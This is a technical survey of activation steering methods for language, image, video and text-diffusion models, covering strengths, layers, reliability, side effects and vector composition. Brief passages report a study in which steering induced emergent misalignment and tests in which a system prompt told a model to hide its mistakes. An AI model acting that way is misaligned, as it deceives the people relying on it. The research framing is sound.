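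**Different units of strength.** γ = 1 means plain conditional sampling for any prompt and model. For a steering vector, only α = 0 has a fixed meaning. The effect of α = 1 depends on the length of v, which varies with the layer and the examples, so a strength that works for one vector may be far too weak or too strong for another.

**Activation densities describe the collected examples, not the model's output distribution.** Token-level guidance works with the probabilities from which the model samples its words. A language model computes its activations deterministically from the text so far, so p₊ and p₋ describe how activations vary across the texts that somebody collected. If a researcher doubled the share of medical questions among the wanted examples, p₊ would change and the steering vector might too, but the model would not. A higher log-density ratio therefore means that an activation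 looks more like those recorded on the wanted examples. Whether the model's text then shows the wanted behaviour depends on what the remaining layers do with that activation, so researchers have to test the output to find out.

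## Setting and combining steering vectors in practice

Using a steering vector requires choosing which activations to build it from, which layer to add it to, and how large a multiple α to add. None of these choices is standard. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, scaled every vector to length 1, yet the best values of α ranged from 4 to 8 in two Llama models and from 40 to 80 in two Qwen models.

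### Which layer and which activations

Many vectors work best near the middle of the network or somewhat earlier, but the best layer depends on the behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Kang and colleagues changed the output language by steering at layer 6 and shortened answers by steering at layer 14. At the latest layer they tried, language steering scored close to zero in all four models, whatever the strength. Very early layers can also work poorly. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered at those layers, the tokens that became likely were less often related to the intended concept.

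*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses each layer's vector to classify the examples it came from, and steers only at layers where the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, exceeds 0.7.

The source of the activations can matter a great deal. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, built vectors for 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee or using many emoji, in three models. They varied the text that the model read and the position at which they recorded its activations. For each combination they searched over layers and strengths and kept the best result. The table gives the average share of answers that showed the target and remained readable:

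| Text the model read | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful signal for a steering vector lies in the model's state just before it produces the behaviour. An answer full of emoji is therefore a poor source of an emoji vector, although it shows the behaviour most plainly. In all three models, their best source combined an instruction, three worked examples and an unfinished answer, such as one that stops just before the word "dog".

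They improved such vectors further by running the model on the unfinished exchange alone and subtracting the resulting activation. This contrasts the same text with and without the request, much as classifier-free guidance does.

These percentages are each source's best result after a search, so a developer who uses one fixed setting should expect lower percentages. Averages over answers can also work well enough. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built their vectors from averages over generated texts and still obtained clear steering effects.

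### What happens as the strength rises

In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM) and then renormalises, where M is the token's average log-probability in wanted contexts minus that in unwanted ones. A token's probability rises with α as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Increasing α raises that average, so most tokens eventually fall below it and become less likely as α increases further.

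The earlier example with three tokens shows the pattern. Their values of e^M are 2, 1 and 0.25, and their unsteered probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6:

| α | Token A | Token B | Token C | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 2.67 |

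As steering gets stronger, the probability of token B rises at first, then falls as A's continues to rise. Only the token with the highest M keeps gaining probability, so very strong steering concentrates the probability on a few words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, in their simplified model, tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths than related ones. This leaves a range of strengths in which related words are still gaining probability and it is still spread over several of them.

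They then tested eleven real models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The probabilities of most tracked tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. When they steered towards joy, words such as "happiness" and "laughter" became likely.

The theory also predicts that the probability of the whole concept follows a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, as steering strength increases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested this by generating 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and using a language model to judge whether each completion expressed the concept. Most curves were roughly sigmoid, but those for concepts such as lying were less regular than the one for joy. In some cases the model began producing punctuation, and in one the judging model had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil.

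The judge accepted any related word, even in text that made no sense, so a high point on the curve means the concept is present, but the answer may be useless.

The last column of the table measures the cost. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, so it rises when a model predicts ordinary text less well. For small α, the increase is approximately

½α² · variance of M

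averaged over contexts. Doubling a small α therefore quadruples the cost, as the step from 0.10 to 0.41 shows. On a million tokens of web text, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this curve near α = 0 in all the models. At large α the increase levelled off, as it should once the output no longer depends on the prompt.

The formula means that steering a perfectly trained model always makes it worse at predicting ordinary text. Some of this change is intended, since a model steered to sound joyful should no longer match the average web page. Cross-entropy does not separate the intended change from unwanted damage.

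Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing α in two steps. Developers first find the strength at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or no longer depends on the prompt. They then choose a lower strength that expresses the concept as much as possible while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a set limit. This narrows the search, but developers still have to test several strengths, as they do with γ in image generators.

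### Steering and prompting in one formula

The effect of a given strength also depends on the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both with one equation:

log odds of the concept = b + aα + kN^q

The odds are the probability that the model acts according to the concept divided by the probability that it does not. The constant b gives the model's starting tendency, a gives the effect of the steering vector, and N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt. The exponent q is below 1, so each additional example adds less than the one before.

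The steering term comes from the idea that a linear probe can read the concept from the activations. Adding αv then changes the probe's log-odds by the same amount for every input. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as a change in the model's prior belief in the concept, and the examples in the prompt as evidence that updates it. The derivation assumes that different concepts have nearly orthogonal directions.

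Suppose b = −6, a = 2, k = 1 and q = 0.5. The probability of the behaviour is then:

| Examples in the prompt | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Raising the steering strength α from 0 to 1 hardly changes the behaviour when the prompt contains no examples, but raises its probability from 12% to 50% when the prompt contains 16. Near 50%, a small change in either the prompt or α can flip the model's usual answer. A vector that seems harmless in short tests can therefore have a large effect in a long conversation.

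Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on persona questions, which ask whether the model would say a given statement. They used up to 128 examples in the prompt and a range of positive and negative steering strengths. For Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted the equation at some strengths and predicted the results at others. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across five sets of questions, and it was the same for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

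Many settings produce probabilities near 0 or 1, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. A harder test is to predict the threshold, which is the number of examples that brings the probability to 50% at a given strength. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured thresholds in Llama and 0.91 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The data support the claim that the two effects add in log odds. They do not show that steering changes a prior, because a fixed piece of extra evidence would produce the same constant shift. The equation describes averages over many prompts, not the response to each one.

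The regular pattern breaks down at large steering strengths. For some sets of questions, it held only for α between −1.5 and 1.5. Well beyond that range, the two possible answers became equally likely, even with many examples in the prompt. Vectors usually worked in only one or a few layers. Steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

### Inputs on which a vector fails or reverses

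A steering vector can work on average and still push some answers the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied this problem with CAA on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found that CAA steered Llama 2 7B well on some of these sets and poorly on others.

Two measurements on the training examples predicted how reliable steering was. The first is how closely the difference within each pair of examples aligns with the average difference. For example, pairs with differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have the average (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. Pairs with differences (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1) have the average (0.2, 0), and the cosine similarity is only 0.20. This average describes both pairs poorly, so adding it is unlikely to have the intended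 effect on both.

The second measurement is how well the wanted and unwanted activations separate along the steering vector. If they overlap heavily, moving an activation along the vector does not clearly move it from one group to the other.

Braun also compared seven kinds of training prompt, which produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. This suggests that better prompts alone will not make an unreliable behaviour steerable. Braun's explanation is that a single direction cannot represent some behaviours well enough. Both measurements are available before deployment, so they are useful as a first check.

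### Damage outside the intended task

Steering can improve the intended behaviour and harm everything else. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stickland and colleagues in which strong steering sometimes reduced performance about as much as halving the computation used for pre-training. The harm can also appear within the task, as Dalili and colleagues found when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthful answers:

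| Method | Truthful | Informative | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 45.1% | 97.6% | 43.0% |
| CAA | 68.1% | 92.6% | 61.0% |
| SphericalSteer, which rotates activations | 86.9% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| COBRAS | 82.8% | 84.9% | 68.1% |

SphericalSteer gave the most truthful answers, but almost a quarter of its answers were uninformative. Dalili and colleagues' method, COBRAS, had the best combined score in all four models they tested, although its answers were also less informative than the unsteered Llama model's.

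Fluency can drop much more. On Falcon-7B, CAA cut a toxicity score from 0.255 to 0.076 but raised perplexity from 15 to 76. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable to a language model. COBRAS cut toxicity less, to 0.138, and left perplexity at 15.

Dalili and colleagues then took vectors and other steering rules made for truthfulness and applied them to unrelated questions. Several methods substantially lowered accuracy on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions) or GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The losses on GSM8K were especially large for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

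COBRAS limits this damage with a support gate, which weakens the steering when a prompt does not resemble the examples used to build it. The gate compares the prompt's activation with the wanted and unwanted examples and ranks the result against a reference set of familiar prompts. If r is the share of reference prompts with better support, and p is a chosen cutoff, the gate multiplies the steering strength by

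min[1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)]

With p = 0.9, a prompt at r = 0.8 gets full steering, one at r = 0.95 gets half, and one with less support than every reference prompt gets none. COBRAS computes this factor once, at the end of the prompt, and uses it for the whole answer.

With the gate, COBRAS kept accuracy on both benchmarks close to that of the unsteered models. A simpler gate, based on distances to the nearest unwanted examples, did the same for CAA and two other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The simpler gate lowered the combined truthfulness score by between 1.8 and 4.5 points for these three methods and COBRAS.

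A gate protects a model's other abilities by turning off steering on some inputs. This is appropriate when a truthfulness vector would only disrupt the model's work on a mathematics problem. But if the developer also wants more truthful answers to unfamiliar kinds of questions, the gate may turn off the vector where it is needed.

Steering can also affect behaviour more broadly than intended. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) derived vectors by comparing a model fine-tuned on a narrow unsafe task with the original model. Steering with these vectors caused misbehaviour beyond that task, which increased with steering strength and then declined as the output degenerated. The result does not establish that vectors from ordinary contrasting examples carry the same risk.

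### Adapting the push to each activation

A fixed vector also pushes activations that already show the wanted behaviour, so Vogels and colleagues choose α separately for each activation. Their method, In-Distribution Steering, uses the largest α that keeps the activation within the usual range for examples of that behaviour. It projects activations onto a few main directions and measures their distance from the centre of the examples, scaled by how much the examples vary in each direction. The limit is the distance within which 95% of the examples lie.

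Suppose that unwanted activations follow N(0, 1), wanted ones follow N(2, 1), and the steering vector has length 2. The central 95% of the wanted distribution runs from 0.04 to 3.96:

| Activation before steering | After adding the vector with α = 2 | After In-Distribution Steering | α chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.96 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.96 | 0.98 |

The adaptive rule prevents the large overshoot in the second row. But it still pushes both activations to the edge of the wanted distribution, because it uses the strongest push within the limit.

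In tests on six models and seven datasets, In-Distribution Steering had a higher average steering score than CAA in every model and produced coherent text. But it did worse than CAA when the aim was to improve MMLU answers in Qwen 2.5 7B, scoring −0.49 compared with 0.04 for CAA at α = 1.5.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, also leave some activations alone. Let v̂ be the steering direction with length 1, and let ρ = h · v̂ be the position of activation h along it. Their rule is

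h ← h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m

and otherwise it leaves h unchanged. A classifier sets the threshold m, and the target s lies at or beyond the average of the wanted examples. With m = 0 and s = 3, for example, a token at −2 moves to 3, while a token at 1 stays where it is. A token just below 0 also jumps to 3, so Herbster and colleagues tested a second rule that reflects activations across the threshold and moves borderline ones only slightly.

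They tested these rules while using a system prompt to tell the model to hide its mistakes or to dismiss people in distress. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, steering worked best around layer 26 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion. Honesty scores ranged from about 62 to 77 out of 100 across the fixed vector and the two adaptive rules, with coherence between 87 and 89. Compassion scores ranged from 71 to 78, with coherence between 87 and 95.

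The methods differed more in their side effects. The fixed vector reduced general abilities the most and caused much more repetition in long conversations. Moving activations to a target preserved abilities nearly as well as reflecting the activations did, except when Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards honesty.

The adaptive rules also improved honesty in situations unlike those used to build the vector, including a game in which players have reasons to deceive one another. A language model scored honesty, compassion and coherence, so these gains depend partly on its scoring.

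### Adding two vectors

Many uses call for several behaviours at once, such as answering briefly and in German. The simplest approach is to add one vector for each behaviour. According to Kang and colleagues, Teun van der Weij and colleagues summed several vectors into one in 2024, and the behaviours largely interfered with each other. Kang and colleagues asked whether the layers and strengths caused the interference. They added each vector at the layer where it worked well alone, and concluded that vectors nearly at right angles to each other can then work together.

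If two steering vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity c, adding them with strengths α₁ and α₂ at the same layer moves the activation along the first vector by

α₁ + α₂c

When the vectors are orthogonal (c = 0), the second does not change the push along the first. With both strengths at 6, the push along the first vector rises to 7.8 when c = 0.3 and falls to 4.2 when c = −0.3. Even at c = 0, the total change has length 8.5 by Pythagoras' theorem, so adding more orthogonal vectors still moves the activation further from its normal range.

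Kang and colleagues made vectors for switching from English to each of nine other languages and one for conciseness, and tested them on four models. They measured whether the answer was in the requested language, how much shorter it was, and whether it remained relevant and coherent. Their score was the harmonic mean of these three measurements, which is low if any one of them is low.

Steering with both a language vector and a conciseness vector generally scored lower than asking the model for a short answer in that language, and results varied widely between languages. Of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B did worst and Qwen 2.5 14B did best. A good score also does not guarantee good writing, since one German answer that the paper presents as a success is short and on topic but contains grammatical mistakes.

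The cosine similarity between the language and conciseness vectors was close to zero through most of the network but slightly positive in later layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains the uneven results and that vectors may need to be orthogonal to be combined. The overlap was larger for languages that need more tokens for the same text, so it may partly reflect text length rather than a shared behaviour.

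Their results are compatible with the 2024 failure, because the two studies used different behaviours and van der Weij and colleagues summed their vectors into one instead of adding each at its own layer. Adding vectors can work, but it was still not the best way to control both language and conciseness.

### Learned steering tokens

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) steer a model through new tokens in its input. They train one token for each behaviour, such as "answer in Spanish" or "use 10 to 50 words". One copy of the model reads the written instruction, and another reads the token instead. Training adjusts only the token's vector until the second copy predicts the same answer as the first.

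They then train one more token that means "and". They place it between two behaviour tokens and train it so that the model responds as it would to both written instructions together. The behaviour tokens stay fixed during this stage, so the new token must learn to combine behaviours without changing any of them.

The experiments covered 15 behaviours that a program can check, involving language, length, capitalisation and number of sentences. Radevski and colleagues trained the "and" token on pairs of behaviours, leaving out four of the 15. The token also worked with those four and with combinations of three behaviours.

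In these tests, steering tokens met several requirements at once more often than written instructions, activation steering or merged fine-tuned models did. Combining the tokens with written instructions improved the results further. The activation-steering baseline followed the standard CAA method, so the comparison does not show how the tokens would perform against vectors placed at a layer carefully chosen for each behaviour.

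The tokens also take more data to prepare. Radevski and colleagues generated answers to 50,000 prompts for each behaviour, while Kang and colleagues made each language vector from 260 examples per language. But a user can add a behaviour later without retraining the "and" token.

Orthogonality matters here too. A training penalty keeps the "and" token orthogonal to the behaviour tokens so that it does not become a copy of one of them. Removing the penalty worsened results on combinations that were not used to train the token. This is little evidence about whether the behaviours themselves need to be orthogonal to one another.

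### Near-orthogonal vectors and separate features

In image generation, Bradley and colleagues proved that adding score differences combines several conditions correctly when each condition changes only its own group of features. Orthogonal steering vectors would be analogous to these conditions if each vector changed one behaviour without affecting the rest.

A simple Gaussian model supports the comparison. In this model, ordinary activations have two independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The steering vector (2, 0) changes the first behaviour, and (0, 2) changes the second. Adding both moves the mean to (2, 2), and each coordinate has the same distribution as when its vector is added alone. If the second vector were (1, 1.73) instead, it would have the same length but a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the first. Adding both would then move the first coordinate's mean to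 3, which is 50% more than intended.

Orthogonal steering vectors can still interfere with each other when activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the coordinates have variances 1 and 4, and the two vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. The best linear probe for the first behaviour has weights proportional to (1, 0.25), because the second coordinate is noisier. With those weights, adding the first vector raises the probe's score by 1.25, and adding the second raises it by 0.75, so the second vector also makes the activation look more like the first behaviour.

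A cosine near zero between two steering vectors is also weak evidence that their effects are separate. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Most unrelated vectors are therefore nearly orthogonal, whether or not later layers mix their effects.

Kang and colleagues measured the angle between vectors from the same layer but added the language and conciseness vectors at different layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, eight layers transform the effect of the first vector before the second is added. The guarantee for images covers the distribution of finished samples, and nobody has proved a corresponding result for text generated after adding two vectors in this way.

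The evidence that orthogonality helps comes from two pairs of attributes and one combination of three, but these also differed in the behaviours involved. A more direct test would be to remove the shared part from one of two overlapping vectors, then adjust that vector's strength until it works as well alone as before. If the pair then worked better together, the angle between the vectors would be a likely cause. Otherwise, the interference would more likely arise in later layers.

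## Activation steering in diffusion models and diffusion models of activations

Many recent image generators are transformers, so developers can add steering vectors to these models' activations during the usual denoising steps. Researchers have also trained diffusion models on language model activations, which makes guidance possible inside a language model.

### One transport map for text and images

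Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, use one method for both language models and image generators. They record activations on unwanted and wanted examples, then find the map that turns the unwanted distribution into the wanted one with the least movement. To save memory and computation, they treat each entry of the activation separately and use a linear map. If both distributions are Gaussian, the map for one entry is

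T(h) = μ₊ + (s₊/s₋)(h − μ₋)

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation. A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the activation moves from h towards T(h).

The map from N(0, 1) to N(2, 1) adds 2 to every activation, as contrastive activation addition (CAA) does at α = 1. The map from N(0, 2) to N(0, 1) multiplies every activation by 0.71, while CAA has no effect.

At λ = 1, unwanted activations follow the wanted distribution, so this setting has a fixed meaning, much like γ = 1 in guidance. As with CAA, activations that already show the wanted behaviour can overshoot. The map also treats entries separately, so it misses relations between them. For example, if two entries are independent in the unwanted examples and strongly correlated in the wanted ones, but their means and variances are the same in both, the map leaves them unchanged.

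In language models, Rodríguez and colleagues used the method to reduce toxicity, induce chosen concepts and increase truthfulness. In image generators, they used it to control style and exclude named concepts, with negligible extra computation. *LinEAS*, a later method from the same group, outperformed earlier activation steering methods at adding and removing concepts in single-step image generators, where ordinary negative prompts fail.

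### Removing concepts from Flux

*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers Flux.1, an image generator with 12 billion parameters. In 19 of Flux.1's blocks, the text and the image have separate residual streams that exchange information through attention. SHIFT edits the text stream after each of these blocks, and also edits a summary of the prompt that influences the whole network.

Konovalova and colleagues compute steering vectors from pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". They average the activation differences separately at each of 512 token positions, which gives one vector per position. In a variant that steered the attention output, these vectors lowered the CLIP match with the cartoon dog Snoopy from 28.3 to 15.9, while a single vector averaged over positions lowered it only to 22.8. The per-position vectors also changed pictures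 of other subjects more than the single vector did.

SHIFT multiplies a base strength by two factors. The first measures how closely the prompt is related to the unwanted concept. The second is the odds p/(1 − p), capped at 20, where p is a classifier's probability that the concept is present in the activations. Exact exclusion multiplies the same odds by a score difference that shrinks as p rises, but SHIFT multiplies them by vectors of fixed length. SHIFT's push therefore more than doubles between p = 0.9 and p = 0.99, as the second factor rises from 9 to its cap of 20, while the exact push barely changes. SHIFT then restores each activation's original length, so even a very strong push changes only its direction.

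The main test used nudity as the unwanted concept and Flux.1-schnell, a four-step version that ran without guidance. The table gives the number of exposed body parts that a detector found in images for 4,703 prompts, and measures quality on ordinary captions:

| Method | Detections | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 612 | 31.63 | 31.59 |
| Concept Ablation, which fine-tunes the model | 342 | 31.81 | 31.25 |
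| SHIFT, constant strength of 25 | 112 | 32.16 | 31.42 |
| SHIFT, constant strength of 35 | 52 | 32.50 | 30.84 |
| SHIFT, adaptive strength | 105 | 31.91 | 31.50 |

Two-thirds of the original detections fall into a category that includes feet, armpits and bellies. Without that category, adaptive strength reduces detections by about the same proportion, from 200 to 34.

Vectors computed on schnell also worked in Flux.1-dev, which takes 28 steps. They reduced detections from 605 to 156, while vectors computed on dev itself reduced them to 152 and the best competing method reduced them to 173. Konovalova and colleagues ran dev at a guidance setting of 3.5. The standard version of dev takes this number as an input and runs the network once per step, so this test probably didn't use a separate unconditional prediction either.

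A single vector computed at the first denoising step worked as well as a different vector for every step. Steering only in the first two of schnell's four steps had almost the full effect on Snoopy, while steering only in the last two had very little. Konovalova and colleagues explain this by citing an analysis in which the text stream accounts for about 90% of the measured influence on the output at the first step and 5% at the last.

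SHIFT can also remove several concepts at once by adding their fields. When it targeted seven categories of inappropriate content, the share of flagged images fell from 40.6% to 14.0%. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.59 to 30.75, although FID improved slightly. This is weak evidence about combining separate concepts, because six of the seven vectors were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89. Adding those six is close to lengthening one of them.

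Small objects were harder to remove. At the strongest setting tested, 52% of images still showed glasses, compared with 93% without steering. Across tests with glasses, hats and smiles, stronger steering also changed more of the rest of the picture.

### Changing style with guidance on

Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, used classifier-free guidance at γ = 7.5 while steering Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards artistic styles. A small network turns the prompt into a code of 16 numbers, which sets how much to scale and shift the activations in the middle and later blocks. Wu and Summa trained the network on about 250 pictures per style with the usual denoising loss. At strength s = 0, the output exactly matches the original generator's.

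Guidance can amplify a steering effect. If steering shifts the conditional prediction by e_c and the unconditional one by e_u, the guided prediction shifts by

e_u + γ(e_c − e_u)

Because the code depends on the prompt, the shifts in the conditional and unconditional predictions can differ. The guided shift is independent of γ only when the two are equal. For example, a conditional shift of 1.2 and an unconditional shift of 1 give a guided shift of 2.5 at γ = 7.5.

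Wu and Summa compared steering with LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, using similar numbers of trained parameters. They chose strengths at which the pictures stayed about equally close to the originals, as measured by the similarity of CLIP image features:

| Similarity to original, steering | Similarity to original, LoRA | Style shift, steering | Style shift, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
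| 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 |
| 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 |
| 0.867 | 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 |

Style shift is the increase in similarity to a set of pictures in the target style. Steering produced 33%, 41% and 80% more style shift, although the last comparison slightly favours steering because its pictures had changed more. For all four styles tested, increasing s always strengthened the style, whereas LoRA's style shift eventually reversed. A single fixed direction extracted from the steering effects achieved about 69% of the style shift at equal similarity to the original. There was no human evaluation.

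SteeringDiffusion acts mainly in the late steps, when texture forms. Without this restriction, strong steering disrupted the picture's content. SHIFT works best in the early steps because it acts through the text stream and often has to change what the picture contains.

### Feedback in a video generator

In *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026) measure the unwanted feature during generation and adjust the push to the remaining gap:

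push = (target strength − current strength) · gain

The gain comes from a linear model of how a change at one layer and step affects later ones. Wan 2.1, one of the video generators Hong and colleagues steered, has about 88 million activation values at each layer. Storing a full matrix of the interactions between these values would take more than 30 petabytes, so the team keeps only 64 directions that separate prompts with the feature from prompts without it. In the main experiments, the push changes the text embeddings that the video layers take as input.

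They compared this method with SAFREE, which removes unwanted directions from the text embeddings, and with steering at text positions chosen by a language model. GPT-4o judged whether each video contained the unwanted content:

| Model and measure | No intervention | SAFREE | Steering at chosen positions | Feedback steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, violations | 36.9% | 26.1% | 31.9% | 14.6% |
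| Wan 2.1, subject consistency | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Wan 2.1, similarity to original | – | 0.671 | 0.785 | 0.613 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, violations | 31.5% | 28.6% | 32.6% | 12.2% |

Feedback steering removed more unwanted content than the other methods without making the subject less consistent from frame to frame, but it also changed the videos most. Some of that change is necessary, since removing gore requires altering the video. The experiments do not isolate the benefit of feedback, because no baseline applied a fixed push at the same place with comparable tuning. Both video models were four-step versions, which usually run without classifier-free guidance.

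### Steering language models that denoise text

Discrete diffusion language models start from masked or corrupted text and refine all positions over many steps. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered four of these models using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each attribute, such as positive sentiment, they selected the 20 features that best separated contrasting texts and shifted each feature by its mean difference between those texts.

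Zhou and colleagues also measured when the features formed. In MDLM, a small model with 124 million parameters, topic features completed half of their growth after 2% of the steps, and sentiment features after 23%. They therefore concentrated the steering on the steps when an attribute's features grow most.

To see why this can help, suppose an attribute responds to steering only in the first of four steps, and a push of size α in any step lowers text quality by ½α². Pushing with α = 1 in all four steps lowers quality by 2, while pushing only in the first step changes the attribute just as much and lowers quality by ½.

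The table gives a classifier's average confidence that the text had the target attribute, followed by a language model's fluency rating from 1 to 5. The figures are averages over sentiment, topic and style at each method's best setting:

| Model | No steering | Plain vector | Features, constant strength | Features, scheduled strength | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34% / 2.3 | 70% / 1.3 | 90% / 2.1 | 89% / 2.2 | – |
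| SEDD | 33% / 2.2 | 97% / 2.1 | 98% / 2.0 | 89% / 2.2 | – |
| LLaDA | 35% / 3.6 | 53% / 3.4 | 95% / 2.6 | 85% / 3.0 | 64% / 3.2 |
| DREAM | 31% / 3.8 | 96% / 3.0 | 100% / 2.1 | 99% / 2.2 | 54% / 3.6 |

Sparse features gave stronger control than a plain vector in MDLM and LLaDA, but the two did about equally well in SEDD and DREAM. In DREAM, the plain vector scored only a few points lower on control and produced much more fluent text. Prompting generally preserved fluency but gave weaker control.

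Zhou and colleagues found that, at equal confidence, scheduled strength gave better text than constant strength in 82% of comparisons. It also gave better text than constant strength applied only within a limited interval, modelled on Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' image method, in 72%. But at equal text quality, the schedule gave higher confidence than constant strength in only 47% of comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when an attribute formed within a short period, as the calculation predicts.

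Scheduling also reduced side effects. In MDLM, constant steering shifted untargeted attributes by up to 57 percentage points, compared with up to 33 for scheduled steering.

### Returning a steered activation to the normal range

In guided diffusion, the model's own score pulls samples towards plausible data, but activation steering has no such pull. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) supplies one by training a diffusion model, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), on a billion residual-stream activations from a language model.

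After adding the steering vector, GLP rescales the activation to a standard range, mixes it in equal parts with random noise, and removes the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides unusual details, and the diffusion model replaces them with more typical ones, but large changes partly survive.

Suppose ordinary activations have mean 0 in two independent coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Steering moves an activation from (0, 0) to (4, 1), which puts the second coordinate ten standard deviations from its mean. With exact scores, mixing in half noise and denoising moves the activation to (2.83, 0.10) on average, so the first coordinate keeps 71% of its shift and the second keeps 10%. Lowering the steering strength α instead would reduce both shifts by the same proportion.

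Luo and colleagues tested GLP on 500 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder directions in Llama 3.1 8B and on three personality traits in the chat version of the model. In both tests, language-model judges rated the target concept as stronger with GLP at equal fluency. In one comparison for an "evil" persona, text steered with a coefficient of 3 using GLP was as fluent as text steered with a coefficient of 2 without it. That fluency was only 34 out of 100, so even with GLP, such strong steering was not safe for ordinary use.

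The correction also changes unsteered activations. Passing them through GLP raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder. Larger versions of GLP trained with more compute gave better steering. But the version for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters, and correcting one activation takes 20 denoising steps, which is far more computation than adding a vector.

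GLP models each token's activation separately and unconditionally, so it can detect an activation that is unusual in general, but not one that is wrong only for the surrounding text. For example, it would treat an activation typical of an answer about cooking as normal even in the middle of a proof.

### Edits from a written description

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow model on activations, conditioned on paired text descriptions such as "Be helpful". To edit an activation, it runs the flow partway back towards noise under a description of the current state, then forward again under a description of the desired one. The same flow model handles every request for a given language model, so a new behaviour needs only a new description.

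UniSteer uses classifier-free guidance when it edits an activation, and its flow model makes both the conditional and unconditional predictions. Shi and colleagues searched guidance scales from 5 to 30 for most tasks and from 50 to 70 for specific concepts. If the scale follows the usual convention, these are values of γ, and the highest are far above those commonly used for images.

| Method | Persona, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Persona, Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | Concepts, Llama 3.2 1B | Concepts, Qwen 2.5 7B |
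|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.1 | 5.1 | 85.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CAA | 28.0 | 80.7 | 81.5 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit for each behaviour | 54.7 | 42.8 | 84.0 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| ODESteer | 47.7 | 11.7 | 87.7 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| UniSteer | 77.7 | 81.8 | 90.8 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

The persona scores, out of 100, are a poor measure of fluency because they exclude answers with a coherence score of 40 or less, so a method could often produce nonsense without lowering its score. The concept scores reflect fluency better because they combine it with the strength of the concept and relevance to the instruction, and a low value on any of the three lowers the result. On the concept scores, UniSteer was well ahead of CAA in both models but behind LoReFT in the smaller one.

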